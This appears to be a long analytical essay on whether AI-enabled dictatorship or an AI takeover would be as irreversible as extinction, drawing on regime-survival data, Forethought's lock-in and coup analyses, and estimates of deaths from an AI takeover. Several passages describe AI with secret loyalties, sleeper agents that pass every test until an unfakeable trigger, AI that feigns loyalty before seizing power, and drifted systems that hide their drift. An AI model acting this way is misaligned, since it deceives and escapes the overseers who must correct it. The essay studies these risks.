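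Popular revolt can start outside the government. Sri Lankans voted out President Mahinda Rajapaksa in 2015, but many of his loyalists kept their posts, and in 2019 voters elected his brother Gotabaya. Economic crisis then brought huge protests and mass resignations, and Gotabaya resigned and left the country in 2022. Sri Lankans have since elected a president from outside the traditional parties, and the country has reached its highest democracy score ever. But Sri Lanka had kept competitive elections throughout, so protesters had a way to choose a new government. Iranians had none in 1979, and the clerics who took over from the Shah arrested most of the old elite still in the country and built a new autocracy. Across their sample, Geddes and her co-authors found that uprisings were less likely to produce democracy than opposition victories at elections.

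Revolt and defection often work together. Finnveden and colleagues distinguish rebellions that a government's own supporters launch or allow from those that succeed despite those supporters' resistance. Crowds in the capital are much more dangerous to a ruler if the army may refuse to shoot.

Finally, rulers may lose faith in their own system. Caplan thought this happened in the Soviet Union, where Communist Party members could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. According to ChinaFile's essay *The Anatomy of Collapse*, Mikhail Gorbachev came to power to find that the country had already lost its sixty-year competition with the West. He had to reform the economy to stop the system from running down, and he could not overcome bureaucratic inertia and public apathy without political reform. The party lost power in 1991. But such comparisons need not lead to freedom.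 Deng's China revived its economy in the 1980s by giving peasants more freedom to farm and trade, while the party kept its political monopoly.

Caplan pointed out that this outside pressure also makes succession harder. A totalitarian government has to choose successors who will stay committed to its ideology, which is easiest if they know little about the rest of the world. But a government that cuts its future leaders off from the world will fall behind its rivals. As long as freer countries exist, it has to risk either falling behind them or choosing leaders who will abandon its ideology.

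### If regimes keep falling at the same rate

Suppose a regime has the same chance, h, of collapsing in every year. Its average life is then 1/h years, and its chance of lasting t years is (1 − h)ᵗ. Geddes and her co-authors found that about 2 percent of monarchies fell each year, the lowest rate of any type of autocracy, compared with about 13 percent of military regimes. At 2 percent a year, a regime lasts 50 years on average, and its chance of reaching its thousandth birthday is:

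0.98¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0000000017

This is about two in a billion. The table shows how sensitive the result is to the yearly rate.

| Chance of collapse each year | Average life | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | about 8 years | about one in a million | effectively zero |
| 2% | 50 years | 13% | about two in a billion |
| 0.3% | about 330 years | 74% | 5% |
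| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 90% | 37% |

If future tyrannies fall at anything like the historical rate, a defender of premise 2 can be almost certain that each one will end, because even a small chance of falling each year adds up over time. The defender doesn't have to know how people will escape. This is the best historical argument for the ambitious reading of the premise, on which recovery is likely and not merely possible.

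However, the calculation assumes that every regime faces the same risk. In a group of a hundred regimes, 99 might have a 2 percent chance of collapsing each year and one a 0.1 percent chance. The average would be 1.98 percent, which is indistinguishable from 2 percent in practice. Yet a regime picked at random would have about a one in 270 chance of lasting a thousand years, roughly two million times higher than if every regime faced a 2 percent risk. Nearly all of that chance comes from the one unusually stable regime.

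Sixty-five years of data are not enough to identify a regime that is very unlikely to lose power. A regime with a 0.1 percent risk of losing power each year would have a 94 percent chance of surviving from 1946 to 2010, but an ordinary regime with a 2 percent yearly risk would still have a 27 percent chance. Seven of the 19 monarchies in the sample were still in power in 2010, but it is impossible to tell from their survival alone whether they were unusually secure or merely lucky.

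Caplan's estimate implies a much lower rate of collapse than the historical one. In a later post on Econlib, he quotes the chapter's estimate of a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government will arise within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand years. If such a government were certain to arise, that estimate would imply a yearly risk of collapse of about 0.3 percent. If it had only a one-in-ten chance of arising, the yearly risk would have to be about 0.07 percent. Caplan admits that the 5 percent figure involves guesswork. It is best read as one economist's judgement that a world government would be far harder to remove than any government so far.

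### Where the record runs out

As 80,000 Hours points out, no totalitarian state has come close to ruling the whole world, so every one has had neighbours. Foreign armies could invade these states, and their officials could compare their lives with those of people elsewhere. A totalitarian world government would face neither threat, and it could let its future leaders grow up in complete ignorance of any alternative without falling behind a rival.

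Other countries have not always helped to end dictatorships. Nord and her co-authors suggest that foreign support for dictators during the Cold War made declines in democracy harder to reverse. A world government would have no foreign patrons, but it would need them less, since no other state could threaten it.

Caplan therefore thought that the greatest political danger was a move towards world government, and worried that "overblown doomsday worries" might provide the excuse for it. This is an early version of the charge against AI safety, though Caplan was also writing about asteroids and global warming. He added that he had never lost a night's sleep over the possibility. His warning applies most directly to a single world government, and separate states could agree by treaty to restrict one technology without creating such a government.

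Every past ruler has also depended on human helpers. Dictators need people to guard prisons, collect taxes and fire on crowds, and those people have families, consciences and sometimes ambitions of their own. This dependence makes defection possible and revolt much easier. The historical rate of collapse may therefore be a poor guide to a world in which AI systems replace soldiers and officials.

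Even a regime that falls quickly can do irreparable damage. The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for only four years and killed about a quarter of the population. Its fall brought none of them back, though in the regime data Cambodia appears to support premise 2, because the government lasted well under the median of 14 years. By Caplan's count, totalitarian governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. A regime that lasts longer can also take up a person's whole life. Someone who was born in Russia in 1920 and died in 1990 lived entirely under Communist rule and gained nothing from its collapse the following year.

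## How advanced AI could close the ways out

Tyrannies have fallen because rulers died, soldiers changed sides or rivals invaded. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that advanced AI could remove nearly all of these dangers. They say that once AGI exists, people could build an institution that faithfully pursues almost any goal for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions. The goal might be to honour a particular religion, to ban certain weapons, to make every major decision democratically, or always to do what one group of people would have wanted.

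The argument has two main conditions. First, AGI must exist, though it need not be smarter than people, and the technology that makes an institution stable might come later. Second, those who hold a large majority of the world's economic and military power must agree to set up the institution and give it the means to defend itself. Finnveden and colleagues argue that this would be feasible. They say much less about whether anyone would do it, and don't estimate how likely it is.

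### Making a goal last

Writing preserves only part of what people mean. The people who wrote the Bible left a long text, but nobody can ask them about a dilemma that new technology has created. With AGI, an institution could store a whole mind, perhaps a digital copy of a founder's brain, if such copies become possible, or an AI that has discussed a huge number of cases with the founders. Whenever a case was unclear, the institution could start the stored mind afresh and ask it.

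The data must also survive for a very long time. The simplest way to protect data is to keep several copies and trust the majority. Suppose each copy of a single binary digit has a 1 percent chance of flipping, from 0 to 1 or the reverse, in any year. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two of them flip:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

If the institution repairs faulty copies every year, a few extra copies make errors extremely rare.

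| Copies | Chance the majority is wrong in a year | Average time until an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 100 years |
| 3 | about 3 in 10,000 | about 3,400 years |
| 5 | about 1 in 100,000 | about 100,000 years |
| 7 | about 1 in 3 million | about 3 million years |
| 9 | about 1 in 80 million | about 80 million years |

A stored mind would contain so many digits that it would need more protection than this. But error-correcting codes are far more efficient than plain copying, and even with plain copying, the extra hardware grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations.

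The arithmetic assumes that copies fail independently. If some common cause has a 1 in 1,000 chance of corrupting every copy at once, adding more copies cannot bring the risk below 1 in 1,000. An earthquake could destroy every copy in a single data centre, so Finnveden and colleagues would spread the copies around the world. Only a global catastrophe or deliberate sabotage could then destroy them all.

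An institution also needs workers who will act on its goal. Human officials have their own ambitions and fears, whereas an AI system might have a single overriding aim. Its supervisors could test it in many simulated crises and examine its internal computations for signs of disloyalty. Relying on such a system requires some solution to the *alignment problem*, which is how to make an AI pursue the goals its makers intend. Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in requires solving only a fairly easy version of this problem. The AI would not have to be smarter than people. Its makers could use slow and expensive safety methods, because a dominant institution could ban any competing AI. And the AI's values would only have to be close enough to the founders' values.

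An AI can change as it learns, even if its original version is stored perfectly. A loyal AI official might study the world for years and come to doubt the regime, much as a human official might. The regime could limit this by regularly resetting its AI systems to an earlier, well-tested state. For important decisions, it could start several copies of the original AI, give each the facts in a different order, and check whether they agree. An AI engineer that worked on one design for months would need approval from copies that had spent much less time on the subject and so had less opportunity to change.

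A disloyal AI might behave well in every test and wait for a signal that its testers could not fake, such as the factors of an enormous number. The institution could respond by closely supervising any AI that encounters something unprecedented. As a last resort, it could stop philosophical and technological progress so that its AI systems never encountered an unfamiliar argument or problem. Even an incoherent ideology might last if the institution prevented anyone from examining it.

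The institution would also have to survive disasters and enemies. Ord puts the existential risk from all natural causes at about 1 in 10,000 per century, and many of those disasters would do little harm to machines. An AI does not catch diseases, and with nuclear power it could run through years of darkness after an asteroid impact. Rebels could be a bigger problem, but a dominant institution could assign an AI to watch each person constantly.

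Assigning a full-time AI watcher to every person would be very expensive at first. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent computing power that Finnveden and colleagues considered roughly equal to a human brain's, or better. At that price, watching eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the output of the world economy. But computing has become between 6 and 300 times cheaper per decade in the past, so after ten years the annual cost might be between about $2 trillion and $120 trillion. An economy run by AGI could also be much richer. And the institution would probably need far less surveillance, since it would mainly have to stop people from building powerful weapons, raising a rival force or escaping into space to start again.

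Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storing information and preventing disruption solid, apart from some uncertainty about cyberattacks, which might do more damage in a highly centralised world. They are less sure that AI can be made loyal and kept that way. They know of no convincing objection, but they can't rule out every source of drift. They are especially confident that stability could last for millions of years on Earth, because an institution could achieve that by stagnating. Leaving aside possible encounters with aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years.

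They also give reasons why people might want such an institution. AGI could speed up research and politics so much that a ruler would face many wars and upheavals in one lifetime. Someone who wanted only to die peacefully in office might therefore invest heavily in stability, and once the system was in place, it might take little extra effort to make it last much longer. Rival powers might also accept a compromise if they could jointly build an AI that would enforce it. A locked-in institution might also protect human rights or make sure that people could always vote their leaders out, so it need not be a tyranny.

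### The old ways out

The table matches each of the ways in which people have escaped from concentrated power with a development that might close it.

| Way out | What might close it | What that would require |
|---|---|---|
| Defeat by a foreign power | A world government, or one state far stronger than all the others | Agreement among the great powers, or an enormous military lead |
| The ruler's death | Medicine that stops ageing, or AI that carries on the ruler's wishes | Medical progress, or AI that stays loyal without the ruler |
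| Defection by soldiers and officials | AI soldiers, police and administrators | Automation of most essential work, and AI that does not refuse orders |
| Popular revolt | Mass surveillance, and machines that do the work of strikers | Cheap computing and capable robots |
| Loss of faith among the rulers | No freer country to compare with, and successors designed to be loyal | Control of the world, or control over how new minds form |
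| New technology that favours new values | Control of research, or an end to major discoveries | A lead too large for any invention to overturn |

A ruler would have to close nearly all of these routes. Suppose a regime has a 2 percent chance of falling each year, half from enemies at home and half from enemies abroad. If AI police removed all the danger at home, the yearly risk would fall to 1 percent, and the regime would last 100 years on average instead of 50. That would be terrible for the people living under it, but far from permanent. This is why *AGI and Lock-in* relies so heavily on an institution without serious rivals.

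Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes the most disturbing way to prevent a loss of faith in a regime, which is to choose what its people want. MacAskill expects that most future minds will be artificial and that their makers will be able to choose their preferences. With enough technology, parents or governments might be able to choose the preferences of human children too. A dictator could then rule a population that sincerely supported the regime, with no need for secret police. MacAskill also imagines Stalin copying his own mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. The regime would then have faced no succession, and nobody in those institutions would have defected.

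People in such a society might have the physical means to undo the concentration of power, as in premise 2, but never want to. Whether this would count as a loss of freedom is a hard philosophical question, but it would make the regime less likely to fall, which weakens the premise.

### How a few people could get there

*AGI and Lock-in* starts from an institution that already dominates the world. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how a small group, or even one person, might seize a country in the first place. They worry most about heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the largest AI projects, and think established democracies are vulnerable too.

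Coups normally need soldiers willing to take part, and soldiers in mature democracies rarely are. AI could remove the need to persuade them. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army buys robot soldiers during a crisis with a rival state. The robots' makers train them to obey both the law and the head of state but never specify which takes priority, so in some situations the robots carry out illegal orders. A plotter wouldn't need to control the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units didn't intervene.

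Some AI systems might also have secret loyalties. A chief executive could order obedient AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to the executive. Each generation could pass this loyalty to the next until the company's AI was designing weapons for the army. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", AI models that hide their real aims until they can act on them. When Forethought published its analysis in April 2025, the deception was still basic and easy to discover, and inserting a secret loyalty into a well-known model unnoticed would have been very difficult. That could change if AI systems replaced most of the researchers who might notice.

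A third danger is that very few people might have access to the most capable AI. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of a system as efficient as the human brain. A handful of officials or executives with sole use of these copies might secretly design weapons or hack into the army's robots. If one company's AI had designed most of those robots, they might share flaws, and a single attack could disable or capture many of them.

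Elected leaders could use AI to weaken democracy without a coup. Governments often have legal powers they seldom use because they lack the staff. Cheap AI labour could let them watch many more people and enforce minor laws against their opponents. If most tax revenue came from AI companies, governments would also depend less on their citizens' work, as some oil-rich governments do already. These changes would require less advanced AI than a robot army. They could also close the more peaceful routes to democracy, in which rulers lose an election or agree to new rules because they still need people's cooperation.

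In April 2025, security forces still depended on people. Military AI systems were built to follow instructions, and human operators were responsible for keeping their use legal. Forethought cites an estimate that a humanoid robot cost about $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 with mass production, but robots could not yet match people at most physical tasks. Forethought stressed that a coup by any of these three methods would need AI much more capable than anything available at the time. A coup carried out entirely by machines is therefore a forecast, while AI that helps human police and officials do more requires a much smaller advance.

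A coup in one country would also leave its foreign rivals in place. Forethought argues that very fast progress in AI might give the leading country such an advantage that whoever seized power there could control the rest of the world. This is more speculative than the coup itself, because the lead would have to be large enough to overcome nuclear-armed states and last long enough for the new ruler to use it.

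### Does anything last that long?

Many people who accept that AI could strengthen a dictator still doubt that the effects would last for thousands of years. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, writes that the effects of most actions "wash out", often within years and even more so over centuries. *Longtermists*, who give great weight to how present choices affect the far future, have often treated extinction as a special case because its effects do not fade. On this view, the effects of even a world dictatorship would eventually fade, which would support premise 2 without anyone having to explain how the dictator would fall.

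MacAskill and Assadi reply that a short period in power can become a very long one. A dictator might at first be secure for only ten years, use those years to gain another twenty, and reach AGI within that time. The dictator could then use AGI to stay in power indefinitely.

A regime whose yearly risk of collapse stays the same will almost certainly fall eventually, but one whose risk keeps shrinking fast enough could last forever. Suppose a regime begins with a 2 percent chance of collapse each year, like a typical monarchy since 1946, and halves that risk every decade. Its chance of surviving the first decade is 82 percent (0.98¹⁰), rising to 90 percent for the second and 95 percent for the third. If the halving continued without end, the regime would have about a 67 percent chance of lasting forever. Even a regime that began with the 13 percent yearly risk of a military government would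 have about a 7 percent chance.

But the risk of collapse has to keep falling for the regime to last indefinitely. If it levelled off at 0.1 percent a year, the regime would eventually collapse, after about another thousand years on average. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether rulers will always face some danger they cannot reduce, such as an unforeseen technology, a flaw in the AI or a rival beyond their reach.

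In another comment on Hutchinson's post, Ben Millwood argues that people who expect the risk of extinction to fall permanently, as Bostrom's defenders do, usually think this will happen when humans settle space and no single disaster can reach them all. But the distances between settlements might also protect ideas and social structures from outside interference. Someone could still believe that survival will become permanent while everything else about society stays changeable, but they would need a separate argument for that.

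The washing-out objection is also a problem for AI safety advocates who rely on it. MacAskill and Assadi point out that it gives priority only to the survival of civilisation. After an AI takeover, the AI systems would probably continue a civilisation of their own, even if every human had died. Anyone who considers that a permanent loss already accepts that who holds power can affect the far future.

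Hutchinson is undecided. She notes that technological breakthroughs have often upset the balance of power, and that AI would produce many of them very quickly. But she doubts that intuitions from ordinary history apply to a world with superintelligence, and she is inclined to give risks other than extinction somewhat more priority than she used to.

The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical about the mechanism. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he objects that something immortal need not have stable values. Cities, firms and nations can outlive their members, yet their values often change greatly. Software can also last forever, but in practice it "rots". Hanson also doubts that one power will take over the world. The only scenario he finds remotely adequate is a single AI improving itself so fast that it overtakes everyone else, and he thinks that is unlikely. He adds that even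 a ruler of Earth would probably face competition from aliens in about a billion years.

Hanson's examples show that long life is not enough, but Finnveden and colleagues do not rely on it alone. A city can't consult saved copies of its founders or reset its citizens. Software usually rots because the systems around it change, and an institution that controlled those systems could slow or stop the change. Hanson's doubts about a sudden takeover also do not apply to an institution that the great powers set up by agreement. Even if aliens ended a tyranny after a billion years, it would still have been very bad. Hanson also worries about concentrated power, because he thinks that central authorities strong enough to limit competition are one of the likelier causes of lock-in. This brings his argument close to the original charge against AI safety.

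Drift in AI values is a more serious problem. A majority vote among copies works well when they go wrong at random. But if all the copies share a weakness, the same new fact or argument might change all their values at once. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a cautious institution could identify such facts and arguments and keep its AI systems away from them. But the institution would first have to notice the problem, and systems that had already changed might not report it.

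Even so, drift would not necessarily free the people living under the regime. If the AI police slowly stopped serving the dictator's wishes, they might pursue an entirely different goal and keep all their power.

New technology might be the best hope of upsetting a ruler. The printing press helped Protestantism spread, and nobody could have planned for all its effects. Finnveden and colleagues respond that a new invention brings down a regime only if a rival group can use it to catch up. A ruler with unlimited loyal workers and control over research could use each invention first. This argument is plausible for a regime that already dominates the world, but much less convincing for one that has just taken power while AI is producing decades' worth of inventions in a few years and other countries can still use them. If such a regime falls, it will probably fall early.

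### Would the AI obey?

A dictator who replaces human helpers with AI must be able to control the AI. The computer scientist David Krueger, interviewed by Mattila in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* (2026), suggested that this control might not last. Krueger initiated the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI and now runs Evitable, an organisation that campaigns against the race to build superintelligence. He described a future in which people keep control of AI but very few of them hold all the power, and said in passing that such situations are "probably going to be transient".

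He gave no reason at that point, but other parts of the interview suggest one. Krueger thinks the people who adopt AI most aggressively will gain money and influence by letting it make their decisions, so they will have power only in name. A company that insists on human judgement will lose to one that doesn't, and governments would face the same pressure. He also thinks the technical problems of controlling very capable AI may take decades to solve, or may be unsolvable for the kind of systems companies build today. Yet he expects superhuman AI within about four years.

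If he is right, a dictator with an AI army might soon be a figurehead. Forethought allows for a similar outcome, in which a plotter uses AI systems that only pretend to be loyal, and the coup could succeed for a time before the AI seized power for itself. The plotter would have made this easier by removing the human soldiers and officials who might have resisted. One commenter on Hutchinson's post worries that a totalitarian ruler might hand more and more control to AI to stay in power, making an AI takeover more likely.

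Krueger's argument from competition is weaker against a ruler who has no rivals. Companies hand decisions to AI because other companies will overtake them if they don't. A world government would not face that pressure, so it could ban more advanced AI, keep using systems it understood, and accept slower growth to stay in control. Finnveden and colleagues have this situation in mind when they say human-level AI would be enough for lock-in.

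The coups that Forethought describes rely on AI that surpasses the best human experts at strategy, weapons design or hacking. Such AI is harder to control than human-level AI. To make their rule permanent, someone who used it to seize power would have to keep it obedient until the last rival was gone, and then either go on controlling it or replace it with something simpler. The years just after victory might be the most dangerous for such a ruler. Rule by a few people could therefore be short-lived in most cases and permanent in the rest.

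If a dictatorship ends because the dictator's AI takes over, the population does not regain its freedom and may not survive. So Krueger's prediction, even if correct, does not support premise 2. But it does give a different reason to worry about misalignment first, because a human tyranny built on uncontrollable AI would turn into an AI takeover anyway.

The two dangers therefore arise largely under different technical conditions. If people learn to make AI reliably obedient, a takeover by AI becomes much less likely, but a small group could build the institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe. If people build very capable AI without learning to control it, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned systems to end up ruling the world, and no human dictator could count on keeping power. The dangers overlap somewhat, because an AI might obey for years before rebelling, or obey one person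 while deceiving everyone else. But new evidence about alignment will often make one danger look more likely and the other less so.

Hutchinson says one reason longtermists have become more concerned about concentrated power is that AI systems understand human wishes better than some researchers expected ten years ago, which makes it seem more likely that somebody will be able to control them. Krueger, who thinks the control problem is far from solved, has much less reason to expect a lasting human dictatorship. Two people could therefore agree about history, ethics and the value of the far future but disagree about whether a tyrant with AI could ever be overthrown, because they disagree about whether the AI would obey.

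## How final extinction or an AI takeover would be

Premise 1, that extinction is permanent, looks like the safest step in the reply, but it covers only the human species. Science, art and space settlement might end with humanity or continue without it, depending on what kills everyone.

If a pandemic killed every human being, no creature left on Earth could build even a radio. An AI takeover would leave AI systems with power stations, factories and laboratories, which they might use to do more science than people ever did. A takeover could also strip people of all their power without killing anyone.

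### What might come after humans

MacAskill described this difference in May 2026, in comments on Hutchinson's post. He thought there was a less than 1 percent chance that an event before 2100 would stop Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars. He expects that AI systems would settle space themselves in essentially every case where AI disempowers humanity. If a biological catastrophe killed all humans instead, he thinks another species capable of technology would probably evolve while the Earth was still habitable. He thought there was a more than 50 percent chance that an event before 2100 would meaningfully change how good the long-term future is, but a lower chance of a change whose effects anyone could predict. He concluded that AI safety is "about who we want to guide the future".

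The claim about evolution is the weaker part. Life has existed on Earth for more than three billion years and, as far as anyone knows, has produced a technological species only once. A disease that killed only humans would leave apes and other intelligent animals, so evolution wouldn't have to start again from bacteria. A broader catastrophe might leave much less. Another commenter, Jari, asked whether the estimate allowed for mirror life. These hypothetical organisms would be built from mirror images of natural molecules, and the immune systems of many species might fail to recognise them. Jari added that inventions of the next 75 years could make it much easier to destroy the world.

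If MacAskill is right, a pandemic could be final for humans but only an interruption for civilisation. Suppose that civilisation would otherwise have had a billion years, and that there is an even chance of a new species building an equally good one after 100 million years. The expected loss is then:

1 − ½ × 0.9 = 55 percent of the future

A successor species would not help the people who die, and its culture would not be a substitute for anyone who cares about human culture in particular. But Parfit and Bostrom thought extinction uniquely bad because it would lose nearly all of future history, and a successor species would restore a good part of it.

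An AI takeover could be more final than a pandemic. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an AI truly indifferent to humans and other sentient creatures would destroy all sentient life that began on Earth. No new species could then evolve here, and whether anything worthwhile came afterwards would depend entirely on the AI.

### How many people a takeover would kill

MacAskill thinks that if AI disempowers humanity, the species has a better than even chance of surviving past 2100, and "maybe" 80 percent or more. His main argument is that keeping humans alive would take very few resources. By his estimate, sustaining present civilisation takes about one part in 10 trillion of the solar system's resources, and the species could survive on a tiny fraction of that. A superintelligence also wouldn't need to kill everyone to gain power. So people would survive if even a few AI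 systems cared slightly about keeping them alive, whether out of concern or nostalgia, to honour a promise to human allies, or to run experiments on them.

Yudkowsky agrees that sparing people would take few of an AI's resources. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), he imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. Leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight would mean giving up about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. He compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault, then worth $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but he won't pay for something he has no interest in. Yudkowsky was answering people who believe that the size of the solar system will keep humans safe. MacAskill's argument is better than theirs because it includes a motive for sparing people, so he and Yudkowsky disagree about how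 likely that motive is.

Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI is very unlikely to care about humans, at least in a way that would help them. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they suppose that an AI has picked up a faint preference for "free people getting what they want" among millions of other preferences. It might still edit people to suit its other tastes, much as human conservationists might edit agonising parasites out of nature. Or it might copy everyone's brain into a simulation and leave them there, where the first person to master the system becomes dictator until the stars die. These scenarios illustrate how many ways there are to care a little. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they predict that the AI will use up the Earth for its own ends and wipe out humanity in the process. They add that the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*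 does not express complete certainty, and compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison.

Ryan Greenblatt gives a more detailed estimate in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which he describes as low-effort and very speculative. If misaligned AI takes over, he expects about half of all living people to die on average, and he puts the chance of extinction at about 25 percent. The table shows how he reaches these figures.

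| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Wider death toll |
|---|---|---|
| AI industry expands until people cannot live on Earth | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die |
| AI wants to kill people, or to change them beyond recognition | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| AI kills people to win or keep power | 5%, if industry has not already caused extinction | About 25% of people die on average, on the same condition |

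The figure for industry combines several guesses. Greenblatt believes that an AI with no reason to spare people would kill them all as it expanded, perhaps by boiling the oceans. Sparing them would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach. He thinks it 85 percent likely that the AI would have at least a slight motive to spare people, but sees a 20 percent chance that a slight motive isn't enough, for instance because the AI is impatient or is racing against other AI systems. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives about a 70 percent chance that people are spared for this reason. He raises that a little because the AI might care a great deal about people or might not want to expand quickly.

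Some readers disputed the claim that an AI that cared slightly about humans would spend a little of its wealth on them. One commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* observed that a shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 percent of the budget on apples. Likewise, an AI that mildly preferred a universe with humans in it might prefer one more galaxy, even if that galaxy were only a billionth of what it could have. Greenblatt replied that he meant a willingness to give up a tiny share of one's wealth, however large that wealth is. He said that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. But humans are the only known example of minds with this trait, and critics doubt that AI training would produce it. Another reader argued that engineers who could make an AI care about people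 for their own sake would probably have been able to prevent the takeover. Greenblatt later became somewhat less optimistic. He put the chance that industrial expansion kills most people, or does something as bad to them, at perhaps 35 percent, and the chance of something effectively like extinction at perhaps 25 percent.

Linch, commenting on Hutchinson's post, finds death rates below 5 percent and above 95 percent both more plausible in a takeover than a rate of about 35 percent. One possible reason is that an AI only slightly more capable than humanity would have to worry about missiles, sabotage or a rival AI, so it might release an engineered virus to remove the threat, while a far more capable AI could ignore people. Greenblatt thinks the weaker AI could also gain power gradually, and that mass killing would only provoke people to fight back. Linch's view is compatible with Greenblatt's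 average of 50 percent, since equal chances of 2 percent and 98 percent deaths have the same average.

The estimates are hard to compare because they cover different kinds of takeover. MacAskill thinks people would feel fairly content with their disempowerment in most cases, which suggests he includes gradual and voluntary handovers. Greenblatt considers only seizures of power by AI systems that flagrantly defy their developers, and he counts people as dead if an AI rewires them beyond recognition without their consent. MacAskill's figure is therefore weak evidence about violent takeovers. None of these estimates deserves much confidence, because they all concern machines that do not exist yet. A range from about 20 percent to near certainty fairly represents how much experts disagree about whether a takeover would end the species.

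Greenblatt doesn't think this disagreement should much change what people do. He writes that even if everyone survived, humans would have lost control and the future would probably be much worse.

### Which survival matters

That judgement makes sense only if something besides the survival of the species is at stake. In their Forethought article, MacAskill and Assadi separate two aims that are easy to confuse. Maxipok is the aim of avoiding existential catastrophe of any sort, while what they call Max-PS is the aim of maximising the chance that "human-originating civilization" survives. If an AI seized control, made the future nearly worthless and conserved *Homo sapiens* as people have conserved giant pandas, the outcome would be a catastrophe under Maxipok but a success under Max-PS.

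The washing-out objection supports the rule Max-PS. This rule would still favour work against pandemics and other disasters that could leave nothing behind. But because misaligned machines would carry civilisation on, it would not favour work on misalignment, which Ord ranks as the highest priority. A strict follower of Max-PS might even want to build AI sooner, so that machines could keep civilisation going after a plague.

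Most people who worry about AI takeover would find that absurd, with good reason. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* that superintelligent AI might not be conscious and, even if it were, probably wouldn't want to fill the universe with flourishing minds. In a 2023 parable by Soares, an AI kills everyone and covers galaxy after galaxy with elaborate puppet shows that nobody watches. If the future looked like that, it would hardly matter that a "civilisation" had survived. The computer scientist Richard Sutton is more relaxed, and has asked whether it would be so bad if humans were not the final form of intelligent life. Yudkowsky and Soares also hope that humanity will one day create minds greater than its own, but they expect a rushed attempt to produce something much worse.

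So a defender of the reply from irreversibility has to say what must survive. If the survival of any civilisation is enough, an AI takeover isn't the irreversible loss that the reply depends on. If the human species must survive, a takeover is such a loss only if it kills everyone, which MacAskill thinks unlikely. A takeover in which the AI kept a few thousand people in a reserve would not count. If humanity's potential must survive, a takeover counts whether or not anyone dies, but so does a permanent human tyranny, as Ord's three categories imply.

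### Preventing extinction or postponing it

Whatever ought to survive, rescuing it once may not keep it safe for long. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad works out how later dangers affect the value of preventing extinction now. His simplest model, which he takes from Ord, gives every century of human life the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. Suppose someone reduces this century's risk by a fraction f, without affecting later centuries. The chance of getting through the century rises by fr. Getting through it is worth v/r, which is the value of this century plus that of all the later ones humanity can expect. The gain is therefore:

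fr × v/r = fv

Halving this century's risk is worth exactly the same whether that risk is 20 percent or 2 percent. In a more dangerous world, halving the risk is more likely to prevent extinction, but the future it saves is likely to be shorter. Even removing all of this century's risk gains only one extra century. A century of life for billions of people is an enormous good, and Thorstad accepts that reducing the risk may be very worthwhile, but the gain is tiny compared with the billion years that Parfit and Bostrom had in mind.

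To get those years back, the danger must be temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations pass through a "time of perils", when they have powerful technology but have not yet learned to control it. If humanity faces a high risk for N centuries and a much lower one afterwards, Thorstad's formula for the gain becomes:

fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × V

Here V is the value of the safe future. The first term never exceeds one century, so any large gain comes almost entirely from the second, which shrinks quickly as the perilous period gets longer. The table shows the value, in centuries of human life, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 percent, assuming a 20 percent risk in each perilous century.

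| Risk per century after the perils | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares a person who has a 20 percent chance of dying on each day of one weekend with a person who faces the same danger every day for a year. The first person should do almost anything to survive the weekend, but the second will almost certainly die within the year and might do better to enjoy the time left.

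Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting a short time of perils. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but neither explains how wisdom would reduce the risk so far and so fast. Some economists expect richer societies to spend more on safety. Thorstad objects that new technology drives most of the risk, and that safety technology can itself be dangerous. A machine for deflecting asteroids could also aim them at the Earth. Settlements on other planets would help against natural disasters, but Ord thinks such disasters account for very little of the danger, and a superintelligence that had conquered the Earth would probably not be "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists".

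None of this proves that the perils will last. Thorstad also leaves aside the argument that matters most here, as too complicated for his paper. Bostrom has suggested that AI could end the perils by placing civilisation under a single entity able to manage every existential risk. Such an entity would hold more power than any government in history. If this is how humanity becomes safe from extinction, the entity's rule would become permanent along with humanity's survival, so anyone who relies on this argument can't also assume that concentrated power will fade.

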